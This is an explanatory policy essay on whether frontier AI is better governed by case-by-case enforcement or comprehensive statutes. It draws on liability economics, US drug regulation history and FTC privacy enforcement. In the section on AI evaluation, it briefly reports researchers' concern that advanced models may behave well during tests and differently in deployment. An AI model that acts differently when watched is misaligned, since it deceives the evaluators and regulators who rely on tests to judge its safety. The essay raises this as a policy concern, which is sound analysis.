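# Case-by-case enforcement and comprehensive statutes as ways to govern frontier AI

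## How the two approaches work and what decides between them

Governments can control a risky technology in two main ways. They can apply general law to particular harms, case by case, or pass a statute that sets duties for the whole field in advance. Lawmakers have faced this choice over medicines, personal data, crypto-assets and nuclear power, and they now face it over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train these models at great expense. American state lawmakers alone introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

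Many of those bills concern harms that courts and regulators already see, such as deepfakes or biased hiring software. Catastrophic risk is harder to address because courts have no earlier cases of catastrophic harm from AI to learn from. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

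Case-by-case enforcement means applying broad existing law to particular conduct through investigations, settlements and court rulings, so the rules build up from decided cases. The enforcer may be a federal agency, a state attorney general or an injured person who sues. A comprehensive statute sets duties for a whole field in advance, whether or not harm has occurred. Lawyers and economists often call rules that bind in advance *ex ante* (before the harm) and liability that follows damage *ex post* (after the harm).

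The two approaches differ in degree, because case-by-case enforcers also rely on statutes, though usually general ones. The US Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, brings privacy cases under a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices that Congress wrote decades before the internet. Some cases rest on more specific statutes. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web. The people who sued it relied partly on an Illinois law about biometric data and won a $50 million settlement, as Curl and Rozenshtein recount. Illinois had written the duty in advance, but it took a lawsuit to establish how much Clearview would pay.

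A comprehensive statute can also depend on case-by-case decisions. The central duty in Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by automated systems, and somebody will have to decide in each dispute what care is reasonable. Damages suits compensate people after they are harmed, but the prospect of a suit also gives companies a reason to prevent the harm.

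### Three kinds of advance statute

Advance statutes vary widely in how much they require of companies and regulators. The lightest kind requires only disclosure, such as publishing safety plans or reporting certain events to the state. SB 53 is mainly a law of this type. A heavier kind imposes duties of conduct, as in Colorado, where developers of high-risk systems must run risk-management programs and assess the impact of what they build. They don't need permission first, but they face penalties if they fall short. The heaviest kind requires a regulator's approval before a company can sell a product or run an installation, as with new medicines and nuclear reactors.

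Regulatory delay keeps a product off the market under a law that requires prior approval, but not under one that requires only disclosure or good conduct. Prior approval also requires the most knowledge, because officials must judge whether the product is safe enough, while under a disclosure law they only have to check that a report arrived and understand it. A statute passed in advance need not prevent harm directly. Curl and Rozenshtein classify licensing as prevention but incident reporting as response, so a disclosure law can bind companies from the first day and still produce most of its information after something has gone wrong.

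### How a precedent forms, and how a statute forms

A precedent usually starts with a complaint. A customer, rival, journalist or former employee accuses a company of wrongdoing, and an agency decides whether to assign staff to the case. If it does, investigators demand documents and question witnesses, mostly out of public view and often for years. Many of these cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding obligations without a court deciding whether it broke the law. Both sides save the cost of a trial, but no judge has tested the agency's reading of the law, and the order binds only the company that signed it. If the company fights the case instead, a judge rules on it, and a ruling on appeal binds the lower courts.

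An enforcement case also affects companies that weren't part of it, because their lawyers read the order or judgment, work out what got the defendant into trouble and advise them to stop doing it. The agency then cites its first case in its second. After a dozen such cases, an industry has something close to a rulebook, though no legislature voted on it, and it covers only conduct that some company has already tried and some enforcer has noticed.

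A statute starts as a bill. Committees hear witnesses and amend it, the chambers vote, and a governor or president signs or vetoes it. Virginia's governor, for example, vetoed a bill much like Colorado's. Legislators tend to write duties broadly and leave the detail to an agency, which drafts implementing rules, invites comments, revises the draft and may then have to defend the result in court. Companies get time to prepare before supervision begins, with reports, inspections and fines. Lawmakers can have second thoughts during the wait. Colorado enacted its law in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had postponed the start until June at the earliest.

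Both approaches are slow, but at different stages. Enforcement can begin immediately under existing law, but it takes several cases before the rest of the industry knows what the law requires. A statute applies to every firm in the industry on the same day, though that may be years after the first legislative hearing.

### Shavell's four factors

Economists' standard way of choosing between the two approaches goes back to Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell, of Harvard Law School, compared liability, under which victims sue for damages, with safety regulation, under which the state sets precautions in advance. Which works better depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to administer.

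Firms tend to understand their own operations better than officials do, which generally favors liability, because it lets a firm choose its own precautions and makes it pay for a bad choice. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), firms differ in how much harm they could do, but the regulator knows only the spread of risks across the industry, so it must set one standard for all. Its best option is to require the care that would suit a firm of average risk, which leads safer firms to spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous ones to spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because each firm adjusts to its own risk. But the advantage can shift to regulation when the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not. Shavell extends the model to this case and finds that if firms underestimate the danger, liability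 leaves them even less careful than in the original model.

The case for regulation is stronger when a firm or person is "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that someone with 30,000 dollars will treat an accident that creates 100,000 dollars of liability exactly like one that creates 30,000, because they lose 30,000 dollars either way. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of 100 million dollars. It may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then skimp on safety, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people.

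A low chance of being sued weakens the incentive in the same way. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm may be spread so thinly that no single victim has reason to sue.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because it needs lawyers and judges only when harm has occurred, while a regulator must also supervise all the firms that never hurt anybody. But regulation is sometimes cheaper, as when checking the height of a smokestack costs less than proving in court what its smoke did to a million people.

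Shavell concluded that, broadly viewed, the law was rational in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and serious hazards to health or the environment mainly to regulators. That conclusion is generous to legislators, and it concerns fields where people already knew roughly what the hazards were.

Shavell's framework should be applied with caution to case-by-case enforcement in general, because by liability he means private damages suits. A public agency need not wait for a victim to sue, and it can sometimes ask a court to stop dangerous conduct before any damage occurs. This reduces the problem of harms that never lead to a lawsuit. But an agency cannot collect more than a company has, so public enforcement does not help when the company cannot pay for the harm it causes. The agency also still has to find out what is going on.

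### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large the gap can get. Suppose a firm worth 10 billion dollars runs a system that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing 100 billion dollars of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × 100 billion, or 100 million dollars a year. That is the figure society should weigh against the cost of precautions. In Shavell's model the firm weighs a different one:

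expected liability = chance of accident × chance of suit × the smaller of harm and assets

Even if a successful suit is certain to follow the accident, the firm's expected liability is 0.001 × 10 billion, or 10 million dollars a year, which is a tenth of the expected harm. If the chance that a suit succeeds is only half, perhaps because experts disagree about what caused the disaster, the expected liability falls to 5 million dollars a year, a twentieth of the expected harm.

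Suppose next that a safeguard costing 20 million dollars a year would cut the chance of disaster in half. It would prevent 50 million dollars of expected harm a year, so it is well worth having. But it would reduce the firm's expected liability by only 5 million, or 2.5 million if half of suits fail, so a firm that looks only at its legal exposure will not buy it.

The figures so far assume strict liability, under which the firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell showed that this strengthens the incentive to take care, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability altogether. A negligence rule narrows the gap but does not close it. For example, a cheaper safeguard might cost 8 million dollars a year and have the same effect on the risk. Under strict liability, if harm always leads to a successful suit, the safeguard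 saves the firm 5 million, so the firm declines it. Under negligence, if courts treat the safeguard as proper care, it saves the whole 10 million, so the firm buys it. But if the chance of a successful suit is halved, the saving under negligence drops to 5 million and the firm declines again.

The obvious fixes don't work either. Courts can correct for missed lawsuits by raising damages in the suits that succeed, but doubling a $100 billion judgment doesn't increase what a defendant with $10 billion can pay. Insurance could in principle cover the whole loss for a fair premium of $100 million a year, but nine-tenths of that premium would pay for losses the firm would never otherwise bear, so it has little reason to buy the policy unless the law compels it. The firm could afford a yearly charge of $100 million, or the $20 million safeguard. But the state would have to impose the charge or require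 the safeguard in advance, and someone would have to know that the risk was 0.1% and not 0.001%.

How much all this matters depends on the firm's size relative to the worst harm it could do. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, object that the judgment-proof problem fits small firms best, whereas governments often regulate large corporations with ample resources and access to insurance. This objection is fair for most products. In the example above, a company worth 200 billion dollars would face the full 100 million of expected liability if suits were certain. But the objection no longer holds for a catastrophe whose damages would exceed even a very large company's assets.

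### Why joint use is usually best, and when it is not

Shavell concluded from his model that using regulation and liability together is "generally socially advantageous". Regulation sets a minimum standard of conduct for every firm. Liability then pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed that standard, since they have the most to lose in court. Because liability adds this incentive, the regulator can set the standard lower than it would if it relied on regulation alone, which spares the safer firms some needless expense.

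American law has often combined the two in this way. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* describes a baseline workplace statute that would remove the risks everyone agrees on but let injured people argue in court that the standard should have been higher in their case. It also notes that federal safety statutes have left room for damages suits over car design and exposure to nuclear materials. Federal law can instead preempt, or displace, state law, which can block such suits.

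Combining liability with regulation is best across a wide range of cases, but not at either extreme. If firms' assets or the chance of suit are low enough, liability no longer leads any firm to do more than the regulator requires. Joint use then gives the same result as regulation alone, and the standard has to be as strict as if there were no courts. If suits are certain and firms can pay for all the harm they cause, liability alone is best. Catastrophic risks are closer to the first extreme, where liability adds least.

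### Rules, standards and mistaken courts

Lawmakers must separately decide how precisely to write the law. A rule fixes what is required in advance ("report within 15 days"), while a standard leaves the content for someone to judge later ("take reasonable care"). Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice largely as one about when to put in the effort of deciding what the law requires. Rules usually take more effort to write, because somebody has to investigate the problem and settle the answer beforehand. Standards take more effort to use, because each person must guess what the standard requires and each court must work it out again.

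The choice therefore depends a good deal on how often the law will be applied. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply each time, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply. The rule costs $9 million more at the start and saves $90,000 on each use, so it pays for itself after 100 uses. A rule is clearly cheaper for conduct that millions of people repeat, like driving, but it may be a waste of effort for something that happens twice a decade.

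A rule can be worth writing instead of a standard even when disasters are rare, because the conduct that leads to them may be common. A reactor may melt down once in a generation, but its operators follow the same procedures every day, so a rule about those procedures would apply often. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to comply with law when they can easily learn its content before they act. If a court gives a standard its content only after the first catastrophe, the ruling can guide later conduct but comes too late for the people harmed in that catastrophe.

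A statute can set broad standards instead of specific rules, as Colorado's does with "reasonable care." For frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a statute that relies mostly on standards at first. Lawmakers would mandate high-level principles for safe development, regulators and outside parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and specific rules would be added as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation rests on stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators can judge a company's safety practices better than they can prescribe them. Someone who rejects those assumptions has reason to want more specific rules sooner.

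Vagueness also discourages useful activity, because courts make mistakes, especially about complicated risks. Schwartzstein and Shleifer imagine a company that wants to build a nuclear plant with a safe design that needs no extra precautions. If an accident happens anyway, a court may wrongly decide that the design was unsafe and hold the company liable for not taking those precautions. Some companies with safe designs will anticipate this and not build. A regulator that classifies designs beforehand can reduce the liability risk for safe ones, so regulation can lead to more activity than litigation would, contrary to the usual complaint that it discourages activity.

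The argument holds only if courts err and the activity is worth more to society than to the company doing it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer allow that regulators err too, although as specialists they may err less. They also set the judgment-proof problem aside. In their model, complying firms should get complete immunity only if even careless firms do more good than harm. Otherwise, it is better to keep liability and reduce the damages for firms that met the standard. So, on this theory, a developer of a useful and moderately risky product has a decent argument for clear advance rules with protection from suits. The argument is much weaker for a developer whose carelessness could do more harm than the product is worth.

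### Four questions for every case

The theory shows which effects to look for, but not how large they are in practice. Estimating their size requires looking at the record of particular fields, and the same four questions apply to each field.

The trigger for action may be a disaster, a complaint, a forecast, or a near miss, which is an event that caused little harm but shared causes with a possible disaster. An approach that acts only after large harm is of little use against a harm that must never happen.

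The speed of either approach should be measured from the first serious warning to the day companies had to change their behavior. That day usually comes well after a settlement is announced or a statute is signed. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that speed matters most for harms that arrive quickly or cannot be undone, since a remedy may come too late to help.

Case-by-case enforcement misses conduct that nobody reports or that no existing law quite covers, while a comprehensive statute leaves out dangers that legislators didn't predict. The statute may also burden a lot of harmless activity.

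Companies pay first to comply with advance rules, and they generally pass the cost on to their customers. When the law applies only after harm occurs, victims bear the losses first and then try to recover the money. A comparison should also include the products that nobody built, though these are the hardest losses to count.

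## Medicines in the United States: from prosecuting mislabeled drugs to approval before sale

The United States has used both approaches to regulate medicines. From 1906 to 1938, federal officials could act against a dangerous medicine only after it went on sale. Since 1938 companies have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, and since 1962 they have also needed the government's explicit approval. Congress made each change within a year of a drug disaster, though a bill was already pending both times.

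### Policing the label

The *Pure food act* of the U.S. Congress (1906), better known as the Pure Food and Drug Act, banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded drugs. A drug was adulterated if it was weaker or less pure than claimed, or if it differed from the standard in the official handbook of medicines and the label did not disclose the difference. It was misbranded if the label was false or misleading, or if the label omitted the quantity of certain substances, including alcohol, morphine and heroin, so the Act still allowed the sale of heroin if the label gave the amount.

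Enforcement began when government chemists analyzed a sample of a drug. Officials then gave the seller a hearing, and a federal prosecutor had to bring the case. A court could order the goods seized and destroyed, but the fine for shipping a bad drug could not exceed $200 for a first offense. In 1916 the chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment and found mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

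The Act did not require safety tests. It banned added poisons in food and candy, but not in drugs.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide treated streptococcal infections effectively, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that Massengill's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and in early September the company sent out the first of 633 shipments. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, and a few animal tests would have shown that the mixture was lethal.

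On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying. The association's laboratory identified the poison, and three days later a New York physician alerted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which by then enforced the 1906 Act. Massengill had already telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors, asking for the product back but not mentioning that it could kill. The FDA made the company send a blunter message and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They went through thousands of order slips and questioned 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities jailed him. Some drugstores had sold the elixir to people whose names they did not know. A woman in East St. Louis told an inspector she had destroyed her bottle, but he found it unbroken in the alley where she had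 thrown it from a window.

The searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed. Patients had drunk the rest, less than six gallons, and more than 100 died, many of them children. Bren (2001), in the FDA's magazine, puts the toll at 107, and AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* puts it at 105. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* estimates that the recall saved as many as 4,000 lives, which is roughly what the number of deaths per gallon drunk would imply.

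The FDA had no power to seize the elixir for being poisonous. It made 25 seizures for misbranding, because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", it would have broken no federal law. If it had sold the same liquid as a raspberry drink, the ban on added poisons in food would have applied. The company paid a $26,100 fine, the most the law allowed, which was about $244 per death by Bren's count.

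Much of this failure came from the wording of one statute. A general ban on selling poisonous medicines would have given the inspectors proper legal grounds for the recall, which they might have handled much as they did. But it might not have made Massengill test the solvent. The firm's owner insisted that nobody there could have foreseen the result. If he was sincere, Massengill was the kind of firm Shavell worried about, one that underestimates the danger it poses.

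### A safety filing with a deadline

Lawmakers had argued for years over how to replace the 1906 Act without passing a new law. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for some years, yet Congress acted only after the elixir deaths. According to the FDA's own history, the resulting bill was neither the first nor the last public health bill to reach a president only after a therapeutic disaster.

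The U.S. Congress (1938) passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act eight months after the deaths. The act required a company to file an application before selling a new drug, including full reports of its safety investigations, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect automatically on the 60th day after filing unless the government refused it or postponed the effective date, to no later than 180 days after filing. The company therefore had to produce the evidence, but it could sell the drug if the agency did not act in time.

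Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes this default and adds that a reviewer had to prove a drug unsafe to reject it. But the text of the Act let officials refuse an application without such proof if the tests were inadequate or if they had too little information to judge.

That power mattered when Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. Germans could already buy this sedative without a prescription, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined a month earlier, because her superiors thought it would be an easy first case. Bren recounts that Kelsey found the toxicity studies too short and the clinical reports more like testimonials than proper studies. Whenever she told the company its application was incomplete, it had to resubmit, and the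 60-day clock started again. The company wanted to be on the market by Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and its representative complained to her superiors that she was nit-picking.

In December 1960 a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reported painful tingling in the arms and feet of long-term thalidomide users. Kelsey asked for more data and began to wonder how the drug might affect a fetus. In November 1961 the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to a surge in babies born with severely shortened limbs. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. By one estimate, thalidomide deformed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. The United States had 17 such cases.

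Kelsey first held thalidomide back because she judged the evidence too thin, before she knew that it caused birth defects. Her objections kept it off the American market for the 14 months between the company's application and Lenz's discovery. The 1906 Act would have let the company start selling at once with an honest label, and even under the 1938 Act a less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. The episode strongly supports making companies show safety in advance, but it is weaker evidence that advance review discovers unknown dangers, since the decisive data came from children harmed in other countries.

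The law controlled the sale of drugs but only lightly regulated their distribution for research, so Richardson-Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors on what it called an investigational basis. The doctors gave the drug to nearly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women, and some kept no record of who had received it.

### What the 1962 amendments added

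Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings in 1959 on a different complaint, the high price of new drugs that did little good. His bill stalled until the thalidomide disaster revived it. By then it no longer included price controls, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* stopped drugs from going on sale simply because the agency had not acted on an application. The agency now had 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing. Companies also had to show that a drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". A well-controlled investigation compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, so the result does not depend on a doctor's impression.

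Other provisions covered testing before approval and use afterward. The agency could require animal results before a company gave a drug to people, and doctors running trials had to obtain patients' consent unless they judged this infeasible or against the patients' interests. After approval, companies had to keep records of clinical experience and report it. The government could withdraw a drug on new evidence, or suspend it immediately if it posed an imminent hazard.

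The rules on human trials dealt directly with the way thalidomide had reached American patients. The effectiveness requirement addressed a different problem, since thalidomide was a good sedative. Congress used the disaster to pass it as well, and most of the later argument about cost concerns the effectiveness requirement.

### Fewer new drugs

The best-known attempt to measure the cost is by the economist Sam Peltzman. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active formula that no company had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 and 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a simple model to the years 1948–62:

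new drugs in a year = a + b × prescriptions sold + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs already introduced

The model uses logarithms of three-year averages for the two measures of market size. The averages are centered two years earlier because developing a drug took about two years at the time. The fitted value of k was 0.67, which means companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year between the number of drugs they wanted on the market and the number already there. With data from after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of 25 drugs a year to the amendments.

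A smaller flow of new drugs could still have been good if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled buyers before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as buyers gained experience with it, and demand for drugs approved under the stricter law should have fallen less. The difference would measure the waste that the law prevented. He found that this waste was far smaller than the benefits lost because effective drugs never appeared, and estimated that the law's net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

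The model rests on only 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs per year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman attributes that fall to market conditions, and his equation predicts a recovery that never came. If the cause was something the equation omits, such as a shortage of promising research leads, the recovery might not have come under the old law either. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the new law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain partly answers both objections. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, although British firms drew on much the same science and had more direct experience of thalidomide. The ratio fell by 54 percent, compared with the 66 percent fall that his model implies for the later years.

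A more important limit for the question of catastrophic risk is that the paper does not cover drug safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate book. The 5 to 10 percent figure estimates what the effectiveness rules cost consumers and does not count the benefit of any disasters prevented. Eight years of sales data could hardly have measured the value of avoiding a disaster that happens once in a generation.

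Other researchers studied when particular drugs became available and found a delay in the United States, which became known as the "drug lag". Between 1963 and 1973, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while new ones kept appearing in Britain, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. The agency approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat from 1962 to 1975. But the same account credits new managers in the FDA's heart and kidney division with clearing much of the backlog, so the statute cannot have caused all of the delay. The number of drugs a country lacks is also little evidence of whether it would be better off with them, since thalidomide would have looked like an example of drug lag until November 1961.

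The argument remains unsettled. A later essay on the Cato Institute's site describes some critics who think the FDA approves drugs too readily and others who think it rejects them too readily, and reports that policymakers gave attempts to weigh the two views an "exceedingly chilly reception". Foreign governments' choices offer some indirect evidence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that Europe long had looser standards than the United States but moved toward the American ones, and that many observers now consider Europe stricter.

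Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, updates the cost estimates with two natural experiments. When the government lowered barriers to making generic drugs around 2017, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. Easier entry for generics discourages innovation, but in Mulligan's model the gain to consumers outweighs this. The accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had far larger benefits because it improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. Mulligan also identifies a harm that earlier studies missed: people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unproven ones outside the FDA's control. The vaccine case is a good argument for faster review in an emergency, but it doesn't reliably show the cost of delaying an ordinary drug. Even these vaccines went through large controlled trials before approval.

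### Why delay attracts less blame

The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. Journalists can name the victims of a dangerous drug, but when patients die of their disease during a delay, nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Delay also makes its own harm harder to measure, because doctors learn much of a drug's value by using it. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for holding back thalidomide, but a reviewer who approved a blood-pressure drug two years early would be unlikely to receive one.

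A hypothetical example shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is sound, but has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would make it useless and kill 3,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of testing would reveal any defect. Waiting would lose an expected 900 lives (0.9 × 1,000) and avoid an expected 300 deaths (0.1 × 3,000), so the public does better if the drug goes on sale now. But a reviewer who approved it now would have a 10% chance of facing an inquiry into 3,000 deaths, and would risk little more than complaints from the company by waiting.

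When the danger is large enough, the cautious choice is also the right one. If the hidden defect had only a 0.1% chance of existing but would kill 30 million people, waiting would prevent 30,000 expected deaths and cause 999. This assumes that the extra year of testing would reveal the defect, which is much harder to assume for AI.

### An FDA for AI

Several researchers and advocates have proposed that a regulator approve frontier AI models before release. In a January 2022 poll quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, 52 percent favored requiring approval for certain AI systems before release. West and Kak (2024), in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, argue that control over market entry gives companies a stronger reason to comply than fines do, since rich technology firms often budget for fines in advance. Massengill's fine of only $26,100 supports their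 argument, as does Richardson-Merrell's continued replies to Kelsey's letters while it sought approval.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether a company may go ahead. The veto also strengthens the testing, because companies test more thoroughly when they need permission. A company with other products in development also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

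A clinical trial suits this arrangement because it measures how often a defined event happens when similar patients take the same drug. Early trials usually look for toxicity in healthy volunteers, and later ones test safety and effectiveness in people with the disease. Researchers know from experience which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. That conclusion applies to later patients as long as they resemble those in the trial.

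A model evaluation can also have a huge sample, since a developer can run millions of test prompts. But the results may not represent the model people end up using, because users can retrain it or connect it to new tools after the test. It is unclear how much a company must change a model before it counts as a new product. Evaluators cannot let a catastrophe happen in order to count it, so they have to measure a substitute, such as whether the model can help with one step in making a weapon. Drug regulators use substitutes too, approving many cancer drugs because they shrink tumors, but they can later check whether patients lived longer. AI evaluators cannot check their tests this way because there is no record of AI catastrophes.

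Much current AI testing is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Both methods are biased toward scenarios that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell are also concerned that training may lead advanced models to behave well during tests and differently in use, a problem that drug testing does not face. They think that studying a model's internal workings, or testing it in realistic settings, could make up for some of these weaknesses.

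These objections apply more to using an evaluation as proof of safety than to using it as a reason to stop. A test that finds a dangerous capability is useful even if a clean result proves little. Kelsey held up thalidomide over gaps in the evidence, but an AI regulator who refused every application with similar gaps might never approve anything, because no test yet available could fill them. The US delay protected Americans because thalidomide harmed only those exposed to it. A dangerous AI model released in another country could affect people everywhere, which is why Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement would matter more for AI than for medicines.

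Approval before release might also come too late for AI, because thieves could copy a model that its developer never released, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf is fairly harmless. An AI regulator might therefore need to approve large training runs as well as releases, much as governments license reactors before they operate. Inspectors would also need to see what companies were doing. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing like that degree of oversight. Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its demands. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. However, frontier training takes so much computing power that data-center operators could probably help detect it.

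Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet but could develop, as they did for medicines over most of a century. They acknowledge the weakness of learning gradually when the worst AI harms might be irreversible. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval regulation and sets out steps that governments should take before applying it to frontier models. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have specific medical uses, though, which makes them much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

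By mid-2026, according to critics, the US government had something close to a veto over the release of AI models, but no public standard of evidence for using it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes AI licensing, describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable went offline for weeks because of safety concerns and returned with new restrictions, while OpenAI delayed ChatGPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. It complains that nobody outside the process knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. A supporter of licensing could make the same complaint. The 1938 Act listed the grounds for refusing a drug and let the applicant appeal to a court, and the 1962 amendments defined the evidence a company had to provide. Any bill that makes testing a condition of releasing an AI model would need equivalent rules, and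 the science to support them is much less developed than pharmacology was in 1962.

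## Personal data: settlements by the US Federal Trade Commission and Europe's GDPR

American drug law moved from case-by-case enforcement to prior approval over half a century. For personal data, case-by-case enforcement and a comprehensive statute have operated at the same time, often against the same companies. Congress passed privacy laws for particular fields, such as health records and children's websites, but no general one, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came to police most commercial uses of data under a 1914 law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, imposes duties on almost every organization that handles personal data.

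### A body of law made of settlements

Section 5 of the FTC Act originally banned "unfair methods of competition". The senators who drafted it considered listing the forbidden practices, but decided that after they had written 20 into the law "it would be quite possible to invent others". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted this history in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so that the FTC could protect consumers as well as rival firms.

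Deception means misleading consumers, for example by breaking a promise in a privacy policy. Unfairness requires no false statement, but the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In 1978 the FTC tried to use its unfairness power to ban all advertising aimed at children, and Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. The FTC narrowed its definition of unfairness to this test in 1980, and Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1994. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts this history in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

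In the late 1990s the FTC began suing companies that broke the promises in their online privacy policies. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) counted more than 170 privacy complaints since then. Only one had led to a judicial opinion, and nearly all the rest ended in consent orders. But they argue that the settlements work much as court precedents do, because the FTC publishes each complaint with its order and privacy lawyers study both. A former senior FTC attorney told them that the agency may then wait to see whether the industry has taken notice, and if it hasn't, send warning letters or bring more cases. Every state also has a consumer-protection statute, and many of these direct courts to follow the FTC's interpretations.

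The FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly repeats a practice the agency condemned in a contested case against someone else, but not if the practice was described only in a settlement. The agency has had little choice but to rely on settlements, because Congress required it to hold public hearings and allow cross-examination when making general rules under Section 5. By 2010, it had not started a rule under that procedure in 32 years.

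Settling costs a company little at first, because the FTC usually cannot fine it for a first violation of Section 5, but the resulting order can burden it for years. Of 154 orders that Solove and Hartzog examined, 86 lasted 20 years, often with an outside assessment every two years. A company that violates its order can be fined, though for a long time these fines were small. In 2012, Google paid a record $22.5 million for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, about five hours of its revenue from the year before. The Supreme Court weakened the agency further in 2021, when it ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the FTC had used to recover money for consumers in federal court did not authorize such recovery.

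Critics say that such a system leaves companies unsure what is required of them. Solove and Hartzog quote the law professor Michael Scott, who thought the FTC's data-security cases were "seemingly filed at random". In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014), Rybnicek and Wright, who was then an FTC commissioner, argued that the common-law method had failed and that the FTC should issue formal guidelines. Their article concerns the competition half of Section 5, but they meant it partly as an answer to Solove and Hartzog.

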